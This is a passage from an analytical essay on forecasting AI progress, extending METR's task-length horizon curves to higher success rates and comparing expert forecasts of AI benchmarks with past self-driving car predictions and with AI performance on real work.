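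METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the longest tasks AI models could complete 80% of the time were about five times shorter than those they could complete 50% of the time. Both lengths were doubling about every seven months. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), treats the gap as about two doublings, so AI should reach 80% success on a task about 14 months after it reaches 50%.

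The same curve can be extended to higher levels of reliability. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses a value of about 0.6. The table gives the results for the seven-month doubling time and for a faster one of four months, which METR found for 2024.

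| Success rate | Horizon, compared with 50% | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Wait at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times shorter | 1.4 years | 9 months |
| 90% | 13 times shorter | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 99% | 200 times shorter | 4.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 99.9% | 2,900 times shorter | 6.7 years | 3.8 years |

Going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as long as going from 90% to 99%, which matches Karpathy's "march of nines". But each additional nine takes one to two years here, compared with about two years at Tesla as he recalls, so even if the rule carries over from driving, the speed may not.

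The lower rows are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The curve may have a different shape at very high reliability, and a long tail of rare problems could slow the last gains in reliability.

Failures also tend to cluster in particular tasks, which a single success rate doesn't show. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that can tell in advance which tasks belong to the first third can use the system for those alone, much as Waymo began in the suburbs of Phoenix. Useful services would then arrive sooner, even though the system would be no more reliable in general.

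### Experts who expected too little

Experts have tended to underestimate progress on recent AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), whereas the car companies overestimated progress on self-driving. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a test of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and says an earlier study of three other benchmarks found the same.

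That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that earlier systems had together solved three, so GPT-5.2's five added two. But experts made a similar error in a later survey. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

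In the same survey, the median expert gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Getting there from 3 hours and 6 minutes takes about 1.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027, so the forecast implies that progress will slow down a great deal.

Other scorecards are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that median forecasts for 2025 were close on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which tests hacking skills. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write AI 2027, a scenario of extremely fast progress, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 16 to 18 months. The scenario was too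 optimistic, but its error was much smaller than the one General Motors made about its taxis.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. He judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders promised within six months mostly happened within six to 18. Todd has a stake in this conclusion because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he also rates his own forecasts as too slow.

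If he is right, a forecaster who learned from self-driving cars to discount everything insiders say would have done badly on AI since 2025. But the AI insiders were forecasting months ahead, whereas most of the missed dates for self-driving cars were two to five years away when they were predicted.

### Test scores and working products

These experts were mostly forecasting test results, while the car companies were promising products. In the 2010s, someone could easily have been too pessimistic about the ImageNet contest and too optimistic about driverless taxis.

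METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do an eight-hour working day. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. The horizon is also measured against a capable newcomer, who needs longer than someone who already knows the project. And AI does worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. For example, code that passes the tests may still be unfit for use.

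Performance also varies widely between tasks of the same length. *Where's my ten minute AGI* uses this to explain why AI with hour-long horizons had not automated many ten-minute jobs. One of its examples was a test of simple computer chores that took people about two minutes each. People succeeded 73% of the time and the best AI systems a little over 40%. The gap nearly closed in 2025, when the best AI score reached 72.6%, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who had treated those chores as a lasting weakness would have been wrong within months. However, matching people on the test did not make the systems reliable enough to work unsupervised in an office.

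The best evidence would come from AI doing ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds from internal OpenAI and Google figures that AI could handle much shorter tasks there than the benchmark trends imply. He says the length of task AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October than those trends predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, and the companies decide which figures to publish.

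METR could not tell in 2025 whether the gap between horizons on benchmarks and on real work was constant or growing, which matters a lot for forecasts. Suppose benchmark horizons double every four months. If horizons on real work are always ten times shorter, they stay about 13 months behind. If they double only every eight months, a thousandfold increase takes nearly seven years instead of a little over three, and the error in a forecast based on benchmarks grows each year.
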